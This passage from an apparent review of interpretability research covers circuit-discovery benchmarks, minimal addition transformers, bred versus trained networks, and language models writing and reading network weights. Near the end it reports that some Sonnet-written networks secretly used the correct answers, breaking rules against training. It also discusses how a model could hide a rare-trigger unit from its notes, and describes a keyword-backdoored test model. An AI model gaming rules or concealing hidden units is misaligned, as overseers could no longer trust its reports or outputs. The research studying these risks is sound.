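In the table below, precision is the share of reported connections that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's connections that the tool reported. For both measures, Tan and colleagues let each tool report no more connections than the true circuit has. The last column shows an average over the 16 networks, and the others show medians.

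| Tool | Ranking score (AUROC) | Precision | Recall | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.945 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.831 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.861 |

Even the best tool typically missed about 40% of the circuit, although the ranking scores look excellent. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a tool ranks a random true connection above a random false one, and false ones are far more numerous. In a network with 262 connections, 15 of which form the circuit, a score of 0.96 means that the average true connection has about ten false ones ranked above it. The tools found nearly the whole circuit when allowed to report more connections. EAP-IG typically recovered all of it when it could keep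 a tenth of all connections, but then about seven in ten of its choices were wrong.

The last column measures how well the reported circuits, at a range of sizes, preserve the network's behaviour. It matters most for work on ordinary networks because, when nobody knows the true circuit, preserved behaviour is often the main evidence that a tool has found it. Subnetwork probing on connections scored close to the top here but found less than half of the true circuit. Evidently, a set of connections can reproduce a network's behaviour without being the set that normally produces it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, called this measure of preserved behaviour fuzzy, and spent 70 hours training their own InterpBench-style network to calculate precision and recall.

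Gupta and colleagues had compared the same five tools in 2024. ACDC did best and EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it, but plain EAP did poorly. They noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly from being trained to perfection, which would handicap tools that rely on gradients. So the InterpBench networks may be unrealistic in a new way. Tan and colleagues got much better results from plain EAP with a different selection of circuits, and the order of the leading tools also depended on how they calculated the ranking score. It seems safe to say that the tools miss a lot, but it is less clear which is best.

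Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Each InterpBench network does only one small task, so it has too few features for a meaningful test. Compressed Tracr networks might work better, because their designer knows which variables share dimensions. Lindner and colleagues suggested using them to test methods that undo superposition.

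### Describing what the components do

Finding a circuit doesn't explain what each of its parts does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used language models to explain the parts. They took the circuits of 84 InterpBench networks, with 163 components in total, and told the models which components to explain. For each component, the model examined the component's activations, proposed a role, and wrote and ran code to test the proposal, with up to three attempts.

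One model's analysis of the "x"-counting network found that the first MLP's output differed in size between "x" and other tokens. This led to the hypothesis that the MLP detects "x". The proposed test was to swap activations between the two kinds of token in both directions and check that the output shifted accordingly, which is the right way to test that hypothesis.

Overall, the four language models chose the right role from a list of five for 67–79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Their written descriptions of the components scored between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

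Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without the prescribed steps. It described what the networks did overall as accurately as the same model had with the steps. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the network and relied only on the example inputs and outputs. A correct description of what a network does is therefore poor evidence that anyone has understood its internal workings.

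In their final experiment, Khan and colleagues tested three of the models on ten components of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model, that are associated with adding three numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on InterpBench, got one component right and seven wrong. It often described a component as causing the answer just because the component's activations were correlated with the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right. Ten components from one network is a small sample, but the reversal suggests that success on InterpBench's tidy networks is a weak guide to success elsewhere.

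### Earlier tests on plain Tracr networks

In the first trials on compiled networks, the results depended heavily on the tool's settings. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the tool ACDC and ran it on two Tracr networks, one that counts "x" and one that reverses a list. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when signals were set to zero, but did poorly when they were replaced with signals from other inputs. This makes sense because zero is a natural "off" value in a Tracr network. But on a trained network that completes Python documentation, setting signals to zero worked far worse than replacing them. Settings chosen on the Tracr networks would therefore have been wrong for that network, which is what Gupta and colleagues feared.

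Swapping can also miss connections that the network uses. In the "x"-counting network, the second attention layer computes its attention pattern from positions alone. Two inputs of equal length have the same positions, so swapping these signals changes nothing and ACDC discards the connections that carry them. Conmy and colleagues had to scramble the position codes in the second input to recover those connections.

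They also found that ACDC misses one input to an "or" gate, a unit that comes on if either of two inputs is on. When both are on, turning off the first has no effect because the second keeps the gate on, so ACDC discards the first. It then has to keep the second, because turning that off too would turn off the gate. A reader who saw only one input would conclude that the network copies a value when it actually computes "or". Subnetwork probing also failed to identify both inputs.

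### What a failed search can show

Failing to find symbolic structure in a trained network supports eliminativism only if the search would probably have found any that existed. Current circuit tools don't meet that condition. On small networks that each do one task, they miss around two-fifths of the known structure, and they miss some kinds, such as "or" gates, for reasons unrelated to how symbolic the network is. The search should be even harder in larger networks, which do many things at once.

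The tools can also produce false positives. Conmy and colleagues scrambled a trained network so that it could no longer do its task. Subnetwork probing still found parts of the scrambled network whose output came closer to the original's, which suggests that the method sometimes finds circuits that don't exist. Researchers therefore need to check apparent evidence of symbols as carefully as an apparent lack of it.

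Compiled networks prove that a transformer can run a symbolic program, but they don't show whether training produces such programs. Transformers trained under constraints that make them convertible into code come closer to answering that question. Language models that write weights without a compiler may provide more varied test cases, though Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) caution in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that the relevance of such networks to trained ones has not been established. Before claiming that a trained network contains no symbolic structure, researchers should build such structure into a network of similar size, preferably with superposition, and report how much of it the same tool recovers.

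## The same task with hand-set and trained weights

People have built transformers that do addition, some with weights set by hand and others with trained weights. In both cases they have tried to use as few parameters as possible, which should make these transformers among the easiest to read.

### The AdderBoard challenge

In early 2026 the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer they could for adding two 10-digit numbers. Claude Code's had 6,080 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), and Codex's had 1,644. He then opened the challenge to everyone and called it AdderBoard.

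A network qualifies if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must contain an attention layer and write its answer one digit at a time, and the code that runs it must not pair up digits or keep track of carries. As a rule of thumb, the same code should work for a different task with different weights.

AdderBoard has one list for hand-coded networks, whose weights the entrant sets analytically, and another for trained networks, whose weights come from a general-purpose learning method. At the end of February the records were 36 parameters for hand-coded networks and 311 for trained ones. By 16 April they had fallen to 10 and 62.

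The adders on the two lists differ in architecture as well as in how their weights were set. In a February online discussion, *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, ks2048 (2026) asked whether anyone had trained the 36-parameter design from random weights. Its designer, Alex Litzenberger, replied that it works only with 64-bit numbers, so gradient descent would probably not find it. If a hand-coded adder is easier to read than a trained one, the difference in architecture could be part of the reason.

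### A hand-coded adder

Litzenberger (2026) explains in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* that the 36-parameter network calculates the total and then works out which digits are left to write. It doesn't add column by column, the way children learn to at school.

For 47 + 85, a shorter sum than the real network handles, the first layer finds each digit's power of ten and multiplies the digit by it, giving 40, 7, 80 and 5. It gets the powers of ten from ALiBi, a method of handling position that weakens attention steadily with distance. Litzenberger set the rate so that each step weakens attention tenfold. The second layer pays equal attention to every position, which gives an average instead of a sum. The network divides everything it compares with the average by the same number, so the division cancels out and we can treat the result as the total, 132.

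The network then compares the total with ten candidates, which are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5, each multiplied by the current power of ten. It writes the digit whose candidate is closest. Digits it has already written count as negative, so the total shrinks as the network writes.

| Answer position | Total left | Closest candidate | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 132 | 150 | 1 |
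| Tens | 32 | 35 | 3 |
| Units | 2 | 1.5 and 2.5 tie, so it rounds up | 2 |

Adding 7 and 5 produces a carry, but no unit in the network represents it, even though the network adds perfectly and its designer can explain every step.

The explanation also predicts what edits would do. Suppose we add 10 to the total only while the network is writing the tens digit. It should get 42 and write 4. For the units digit, it recalculates the total, gets 132 − 140 = −8, and writes 0, the closest candidate. The answer should be 140.

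The design has the same weakness as Carmantini and colleagues' networks, since it packs a string of digits into one activation. The total can have 11 digits, but a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about 7. The powers of ten also depend on the start, plus and equals signs being exactly 11 positions apart, so the network can't add longer numbers. Trained adders can fail on longer numbers too. A commenter in the same online discussion gave the 311-parameter network 12345678900 + 1, and it answered 96913456789. We know why Litzenberger's network would fail, but the trained network's answer is much harder to explain.

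### MicroAdder

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained 57-parameter network that got all 10,010 of AdderBoard's test sums right. The network is smaller than the 62-parameter record, although the April list still showed only MicroAdder's 67-parameter predecessor.

MicroAdder writes numbers units first, so 47 + 85 = 132 becomes 74 + 58 = 231. Three parameters place the ten digits at equal intervals along an arc of a circle. The tens digits of both numbers share one position code, as do the hundreds digits, and so on. The single attention head uses only these codes to select positions, and one learned angle shifts its attention forward by one place. After writing the units digit, the network therefore attends about equally to the two tens digits, 4 and 8, and averages their vectors.

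The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them. The averages for 4 and 8, 3 and 9, and 5 and 7 all lie in the direction of 6. So the direction encodes the sum, here 12, and only the length depends on which two digits were added. Two hidden units then detect whether there is a carry, and training failed when there was only one.

Much of this reading comes from *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive page about the network's 67-parameter predecessor. To cut the parameters from 67 to 57, Zarechnev used one set of ten weights for three purposes: preparing digits for the attention head to average, writing the hidden units' results back, and choosing the output digit. He found that the network then reached a "qualitatively different solution". For example, the normalization step most strongly amplifies a dimension that holds digits in the 67-parameter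 network, but one that holds position in the 57-parameter network.

The write-up also gives two accounts of how the network handles carries. The introduction says the network has to predict them by looking ahead at the input digits. A later passage says that reusing weights led the network to pass carries along through its own output. Either method could work. The second could work because a column produced a carry if its two digits add up to 9 or 10 more than the digit the network wrote there.

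A simple edit could tell the two methods apart. In 45 + 84, the network writes 9 as the units digit. Suppose someone changes that 9 to 0 before the network writes the tens digit. If the network gets carries from its own output, the tens digit should change from 2 to 3. If it uses only the input digits, the tens digit should stay the same. We can decode MicroAdder's digit sums, but we can't be sure how it carries until someone runs a test like this.

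Interpreting the trained network took more work than interpreting Litzenberger's, because he had his interpretation before he built the network. Zarechnev and the AI model Claude spent nine sessions shrinking a 242-parameter network in 12 steps. At each step they inspected the trained weights for parts that were unused or nearly identical, then removed or merged them. For example, an earlier version allowed training to place the digits on an ellipse, but the two axes came out within 0.5% of each other, so they replaced the ellipse with a circle. Training found the final values, but people and Claude had already built in much of the structure that makes them readable.

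Zarechnev compared his trained network of 57 parameters with hand-coded networks of 36 to 40 and estimated that learning the solution takes 1.43 times as many parameters as hand-coding it. The smallest hand-coded network now has 10 parameters, which raises the ratio to 5.7. Since the ratio quadrupled in a few weeks, it mostly reflects how much effort people have put into finding smaller networks.

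### An earlier trained adder

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) is the most thorough analysis of a trained adder. It studies a one-layer transformer that adds 5-digit numbers and writes the answer from the highest digit down. This order makes carries difficult, because the network has to compute them before it writes the lower digits.

They worked out that any correct method has to find three things for each column: the sum without carries, whether that sum is at least 10, and whether it is 9, in which case a carry from the right would pass through. Then they looked for these operations in the network. For the thousands digit, one attention head adds the thousands column. A second checks whether the hundreds column produces a carry or adds up to 9, and a third checks whether the tens column produces a carry.

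They tested this by replacing each head's output with its average. On sums that need no carries, replacing the output of the head that adds the current column raised the network's error score from 0.05 to 3.7, while replacing that of either other head raised it only to 0.08.

The reading also predicted a failure. To add 445 and 555, the network has to pass a carry from the units through two columns that add up to 9. But for the thousands digit it looks no further right than the tens, where it finds a 9 and no carry. Quirke and Barez checked, and the network was indeed unreliable on sums like this, although it could manage 45 + 55. Predicting an error nobody had noticed is strong evidence for a reading, and MicroAdder's has nothing comparable. (Slightly larger transformers have since learned to handle long carries.)

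Still, the interpretation has gaps, even though the network has only one layer and does one task that everyone already understands. The network handles the highest digits by a different method, which Quirke and Barez did not work out. They also believed that the MLP stores a table with an answer for each of the 60 possible combinations of the heads' results, but had not confirmed this by experiment. They chose to study a network with three heads because its attention patterns were easier to interpret than those of networks with two or four.

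### Counting parameters and reading them

Entrants disagree about what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts a number once even if the network uses it in several places, and doesn't count fixed position codes. Litzenberger wrote that his network has 95 parameters if you count every nonzero number, 36 if you leave out weights that just copy a value, and as few as 12 under looser rules. The notes to his code, *TinyAdder*, include a 9-parameter version that he admits stretches the rules. ks2048 pointed out that the 36-parameter version contains a 14-by-5 table of numbers, all of which could arguably count. Litzenberger replied that most of them are zero.

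Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a rival contest with stricter rules, under which parameters that stay fixed during training also count. MicroAdder has ten fixed parameters, so it would probably score worse in that contest.

The requirement to use a transformer matters more than any of this. Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* estimates that a recurrent network could add with fewer than ten parameters, using one unit for the current digit and one for the carry. Such a network would also be easier to read than anything on AdderBoard.

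A network that reuses the same few numbers isn't necessarily hard to read, because its hidden states can keep separate meanings even if its weights share values. The hand-set exclusive-or network has six weights and three thresholds, but only four different values: 1, −1, 0.5 and 1.5. Its "or" and "and" units both have input weights of 1, yet readers can still tell them apart.

Reuse causes more trouble when one number has to satisfy several requirements at once. AdderBoard's notes on the 10-parameter network mention "gate tying via algebraic identity" and a "merged carry scalar". Its designer can presumably still decode every state, but someone who sees only the ten numbers would have to reconstruct the algebra to explain their values. They also couldn't adjust one part of the network without disturbing others. In a trained network, forcing weights to serve several purposes can also change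 the method that training finds. After MicroAdder's last compression, its readers had to restart their analysis of the carries.

### The skull that people bred

People can also shape a network's weights without ever looking at them. On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred pictures, each drawn by its own small network. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, visitors picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered and combined the chosen networks to produce the next batch. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Anyone can therefore see what a hidden unit does by running the network on every pixel and displaying the unit's activations as an image.

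In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) started with a Picbreeder network that draws a skull. They gave a second network the same layout but random weights, then trained it by gradient descent until it drew practically the same picture.

The two networks were very different internally. The bred network was symmetric from its early layers onwards, and some of its units corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network's units showed irregular patchworks, and the skull became symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network just distorted the picture.

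Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should vary separately affect one another. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce such representations, possibly even in large language models. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

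The evidence comes from three pictures: the skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to show, though they tried to pick representative ones for both networks and published the rest. They also considered the objection that the trained network's features might be clean directions that don't line up with individual units. The trained network still looked disorganised when they tried principal components and when they changed the weights in random directions. These results weaken the objection but don't rule out a less obvious reading.

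The comparison also favours the bred network. Picbreeder made random changes to networks to produce new pictures, and visitors kept the ones they found interesting. Networks that changed in coherent ways had more descendants, so the process selected for the property that the weight changes test. Nothing in the second network's training rewarded this property. The difference between the networks is real, but the selection makes it less surprising, and it doesn't show that gradient descent couldn't produce cleaner networks if something rewarded them.

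Nobody designed the skull network's hidden representations. People chose pictures, not weights, and still ended up with units that are fairly easy to label. But labels like "mouth" came from inspecting the units afterwards, and unlike a tensor product, the network has no formula for decoding states nobody has seen.

### What a cleaner representation is good for

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) provides a better-matched comparison of hand-set and trained weights, because both networks have the same architecture. The task is to compute the absolute value of *x*. The hand-set network adds max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), so all later computation treats positive and negative inputs alike. Lehman and Stanley couldn't get a trained network of the same effective size to learn the function, so both networks have four layers of 20 units, most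 of which are unused in the hand-set network.

They then retrained both networks using only positive values of *x*, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times. Afterwards, the hand-set network still gave nearly correct answers for negative values, while the trained one had become much less accurate. But the hand-set network needed the slope to change in small steps, and its advantage disappeared when the new target was a sawtooth that didn't fit the network's symmetry.

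The bred pictures gave similar results. When Lehman and Stanley retrained networks on part of the skull, the bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained one gradually corrupted it. Both networks forgot badly when the change was an X painted on one side, which is unrelated to how the bred network represents a skull. Adding spare units to the bred networks also made them forget more.

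Most of the new targets came from changing the bred networks' own weights, which gave those networks an advantage. The bred skull network still did better with targets from an image-editing program, though not every target worked equally well. This is decent evidence that two networks with the same outputs can differ in ways that affect later learning, provided the next task suits the cleaner network.

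Gradient descent can sometimes do better than it did on the skull. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised networks for the same kind of task, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues train a second network to compress the hidden activations of the first, and reward the first for being easy to compress. The first network's units then draw much more regular patterns. On a division task, a transformer trained this way typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps before it could solve new problems. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote both this paper and the original one, so more tests by people with less invested in the idea would be useful.

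The case for fracture in large language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues' first example is that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, which they take as evidence of separate mechanisms. But a single mechanism could also fail if the words for animals interfered with its input, and GPT-4 got such sums right. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* examined the internals of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the same module calculates 7 + 9, the day two days after Friday, and similar answers about months. The researchers confirmed this with causal tests. This is only one shared mechanism in one model, but it is the kind of reuse that Kumar and colleagues feared conventional training would miss.

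## Network weights written by language models

Most of the hand-set networks so far came from people or from compilers that people wrote. On 2 November 2026, four MIT researchers reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) that a general-purpose language model could set weights too. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to identify, repair and write neural networks without gradient descent, which they called weight-space programming. By the end of the month, other groups had repeated the main experiments, built benchmarks and steered a real tractor with written weights (*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, 2026).

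A language model can also explain in plain English what each part of a network it writes is for. But the explanation might be wrong, so someone has to check it against the weights.

### What GPT-6 Astra wrote

The original post reports eight experiments, which differ in the tools Astra could use. Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra worked from the raw numbers in some of the experiments, but wrote Python programs when it analysed and edited language models.

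In the most relevant experiments, Astra received the rules and source code of a game from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, along with the layout of a network whose weights were all zero. It had to supply every weight in a single reply, without running code or playing the game.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra's network scored 517 in Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. A network that Takehi and colleagues trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard method of learning from rewards, scored 25. The trained networks were slightly better at Asterix (55 against 53) and much better at Seaquest (89 against 53). Astra's lead in Breakout is probably due in part to the weakness of the PPO network it was compared with. Goworek and colleagues, who replicated the work at the Alan Turing Institute, cite a score of 679 for a well-tuned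 version of PPO, though the setups may differ.

The researchers' own three attempts at Breakout produced networks that scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra wasn't reproducing a network from its training data, they asked it for networks for two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The new networks averaged 515, while the network for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing in either version.

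### Reading the Breakout network back

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's Breakout network are nonzero. The network uses six of the 32 units in its first hidden layer. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second hidden layer moves the paddle towards that column, and the network ignores the bricks.

The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000. Such large weights greatly amplify small differences in a unit's input, so the unit works like an on/off switch. By contrast, a network trained with PPO uses nearly all its weights, which have a median size of 0.08 and none above 9.

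To check whether the network works as Astra described, Goworek and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate session of Astra to translate the weights into Python. They told both models not to run the network or the game, so the models had to work out the strategy from the weights and the rules. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both readings matched Astra's notes on its design. The models also succeeded when they knew nothing about the game.

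Identical moves don't prove that the program and the network take the same steps. However, the models derived their programs from the weights and didn't fit them to the network's moves, so a wrong account of the steps would probably have led to some wrong moves. A further test would be to set the two direction units, while the ball is moving right, to the values they have when it moves left. The paddle should then head for the wrong column, and the reading predicts which one.

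The same models also translated weaker networks, including one by Claude Opus 4.5 that scored 1, and the resulting programs reproduced all of the networks' mistakes. A written network can therefore be readable even if it plays badly, apparently because it began as a set of rules.

This raises the question of why anyone would turn the rules into a network. Maier noted that the original post never compared its networks with ordinary code for the same strategy. Goworek and colleagues made that comparison and found that every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Claude Opus 5 scored 580 at Breakout with a program and about 31 with a network. Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs.

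Written weights did much worse on handwritten digits, which nobody can recognise with a few simple rules. Without seeing any images, Astra wrote three classifiers that averaged 50% accuracy. A trained network of the same design reached 97%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit reached 82%. Astra wrote the first layer to detect strokes, loops and patches of ink. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 set the 5,994 weights of another digit classifier and found that it also relied on the kind of hand-crafted features used before deep learning.

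### Making readability part of the task

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent, usually Claude Opus 5.5, for weights that people can understand. The agent writes code that sets every weight of a small transformer and explains each change. A fixed program tests the transformer on 200 examples and returns its accuracy, and the agent revises the code, repeating this cycle 30 to 50 times. The agent is told not to use any kind of training and to aim for the highest accuracy, but to prefer "human-understandable structure in the weights" when other things are equal.

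Mehta and colleagues use "transparent transformer" to mean roughly one whose workings a person can follow from a short explanation. Carmantini and colleagues' standard was a formula that decodes every state. An explanation in words is easier to follow than a formula but less exact.

Thirteen of the 17 tasks, such as multiplying five-digit numbers or sorting digits, have a known method. Opus made two attempts at each of these 13, and all 26 scored 100% on 2,000 new examples. It usually reached that accuracy early and spent most of its time shrinking the network, from about 3,400 parameters to about 200. Two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, were nearly as accurate, but their networks were far larger. The median size of the smallest accurate network was 41,600 parameters for Sonnet and 100,000 for Haiku, compared with 166 for Opus.

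One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *A* and *B*, by repeatedly replacing the pair with their difference followed by the smaller number. Starting from 84 and 36, the pairs are (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12), (0, 12) and (12, 0), so the answer is 12. The network repeats one block of three hidden units 1,000 times, which is just enough for numbers up to 999, since 999 and 1 take all 1,000 rounds.

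The other four tasks involve ordinary English. The best network for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative looks for 1,515 hand-written word patterns and reverses positive evidence that follows a negating word. Opus's networks sorted questions into six types correctly 87% of the time. On deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, they scored lower than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

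Mehta and colleagues also used the method to predict brain activity. Here the agent wrote only the features, and ordinary regression fitted the weights connecting them to the recordings. The written features predicted the brain activity of people looking at photographs better than seven older hand-designed models did. In higher visual areas, for example, their predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.317, against 0.256 for the best of the seven. AlexNet, a trained image network, reached 0.391 in those areas but did no better than the written features in early visual areas.

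The readable features were especially useful in a study of people listening to stories. During the search, the prediction score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104, well above the 0.079 of GPT-2 XL, a trained language model. Mehta and colleagues saw that the new features encoded only a word's position in the story. The features were tracking an unusual signal at the beginning and end of each brain scan, unrelated to language. With an unreadable model, the jump could easily have looked like a discovery about how brains process language.

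### A logic network, unit by unit

One of Opus's networks evaluates expressions such as "1 and 0 or 1 xor 1 and 0" from left to right ("xor" means exclusive or). Each character has a cell that holds one number, the value of the expression so far. An attention head copies this value from the previous cell, and two hidden units combine it with the current digit. The network repeats this step ten times, which is enough to carry the result to the equals sign at the end.

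Each hidden unit outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let *S* be the value so far and *b* the current digit. *A* is 1 if the operation is "and", *X* is 1 if it is "xor", and both are 0 if it is "or". The units calculate:

first unit = max(0, *b* + *S* − *A*)

second unit = max(0, 2(*b* + *S*) + *X* − *A* − 3)

The new value is the first unit minus the second.

| Next part of the expression | Value so far | First unit | Second unit | New value |
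|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| or 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| xor 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit adds the two values, then subtracts 1 if the operation is "and". The second corrects the sum when both values are 1, subtracting 1 for "or" and 2 for "xor", and is never active for "and". Forcing the second unit to 0 throughout should change the fourth row's result from 0 to 2 and the final answer from 0 to 1.

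We can also tell from this reading that longer expressions would need more than ten steps. Expressions of more than 12 characters would also need a different position code, because the network marks positions by angles 30 degrees apart, which repeat after 12 characters.

Opus's published description of this network correctly explains what the parts do, but it gives the constant in the second unit as 2 instead of 3. With that value, "1 or 1" comes out as 0. The mistake probably arose because the network stores each value with 0.5 subtracted. Doubling this 0.5 would supply the missing 1 in the second unit, but the first unit would then need an extra 0.5, which the description leaves out.

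### Whether the explanations match the weights

To test such explanations, Mehta and colleagues had Opus describe its best network for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session of Opus then rebuilt the network from the description. All the rebuilt networks for the 13 tasks with known methods scored 100%, but so did networks from sessions that received no description, because Opus can build these networks without one. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of the explanation. The rebuilt logic networks were perfect even though they started from an imperfect formula.

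The sizes of the networks are better evidence that the descriptions conveyed the design. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.7 times as many parameters as the originals, while those built without a description had about 2,000 times as many. On the English tasks, the rebuilt networks' errors were also more similar to the originals' errors, with an average correlation of 0.74, against 0.51 for networks built without a description.

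Opus designed, explained, rebuilt and audited these networks. Sessions of the same model may share assumptions that never appear in the text, which could be how the rebuilders got past the wrong constant. The rebuilding would be more convincing if a person or another company's model did it. Goworek and colleagues' test of the Breakout network is better in this respect, because Anthropic's model read weights that OpenAI's model wrote.

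Mehta and colleagues also checked whether the agents had secretly trained their networks. They reran the code with altered data to see whether the weights changed. In 50 of Sonnet's 1,341 versions, the weights depended on the correct answers, which broke the rules. Another 215 could not be checked. None of Opus's versions failed, though 31 could not be checked.

OpenAI hides most of Astra's reasoning, so nobody outside the company can see exactly how Astra arrived at the Breakout network. This doesn't matter much for understanding what the network does, because Astra's notes are a hypothesis that anyone can check against the weights.

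The hidden reasoning matters more when a network is too large to read in full. A designer could add a unit that responds only to one rare input and leave it out of the notes. Tests on ordinary inputs would probably miss it. A careful reader could find the unit among 815 nonzero weights, but might not among millions. Mehta and colleagues accept that their method relies on honest explanations and that stronger agents will need continued checking.

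### Proving that a network meets its specification

Another way to rule out unexpected outputs is to prove that the network gives the correct output for every possible input. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved this for networks that Claude models wrote from plain-language specifications. The tasks included finding the day of the week for a date and checking whether a card number is valid.

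A network that is correct on paper can still go wrong because computers round numbers. But a 32-bit floating-point number can exactly represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If all the weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms that a unit adds never total more than 2²⁴, no rounding occurs, whatever order the computer adds them in. Running the network on every input then proves that it works. A similar rule covers simple binary fractions.

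Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 networks with this rule and related methods. The card-number network has 10¹⁶ possible inputs, far too many to try, but the hidden units' totals can reach only 145 states as the digits come in, so the check takes a tenth of a second.

The proofs also show where a network stops working. One network that finds shortest paths is correct only up to a distance of 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted that on a chain of links, each of length 5, it would first fail at the 820th link, and it did. In the day-of-week network, the language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, so every date came out a day off until the constant was corrected.

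They then generated 30 new specifications with random details, such as calendars with unusual week lengths. Opus 5.5's first attempt was provably exact for 25 of them. The other five were tax schedules, and those networks were within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole dollar.

For ten of the original tasks, they also trained the same architectures by gradient descent, and they proved two reasons why such training can fail. The first generalizes Marcus's finding that a network can't learn to use an input that is never active in training. In the day-of-week task, this problem can affect the inputs that mark the century. The second is that, for checksums like the one for card numbers, the gradient contains almost no information about which checksum is correct. Training also failed in three other ways that they have not explained.

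Such a proof concerns the network's output, so it doesn't confirm any account of the hidden units. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler for someone who needs only the rule.

### Reading weights that came from training

Language models are much less reliable at reading trained networks than written ones. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave 1,461 problems about small networks to GPT-6 Astra, which could analyse the weights with its own programs and run a network up to 50 times. Astra solved all 448 problems whose answers follow from the weights alone, but only 69% of those that depend on how a network behaves on real data Astra hadn't seen. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights. In the failures they analysed, Astra had relied on unchecked false assumptions,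 such as that networks with similar weights behave alike. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks, so these limits may not last.

Without tools, models seem to depend on clues in the first and last layers. In the original post, Astra correctly named the games that four trained networks played, but each first-layer weight corresponded to a particular square of the game's grid and a labelled type of object. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned these weights into a heatmap with three lines of Python, and a person can easily spot Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

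Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own, and Astra usually recovered the layout but not how the game works. For example, it found all nine holes in a version of Whac-A-Mole and named the game, but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, showed how a language model can fill gaps from memory. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of images in ten classes. Opus correctly identified two groups in the output weights, corresponding to vehicles and animals. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Opus still found the two groups, but it relied on the usual class order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. These were mostly single runs, but the test distinguishes reading the weights from recognising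 a familiar dataset.

Such mistakes would be serious in a safety check. Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. Astra distinguished this model from a clean one in all ten attempts, but it never found the keyword or described what the model would do.

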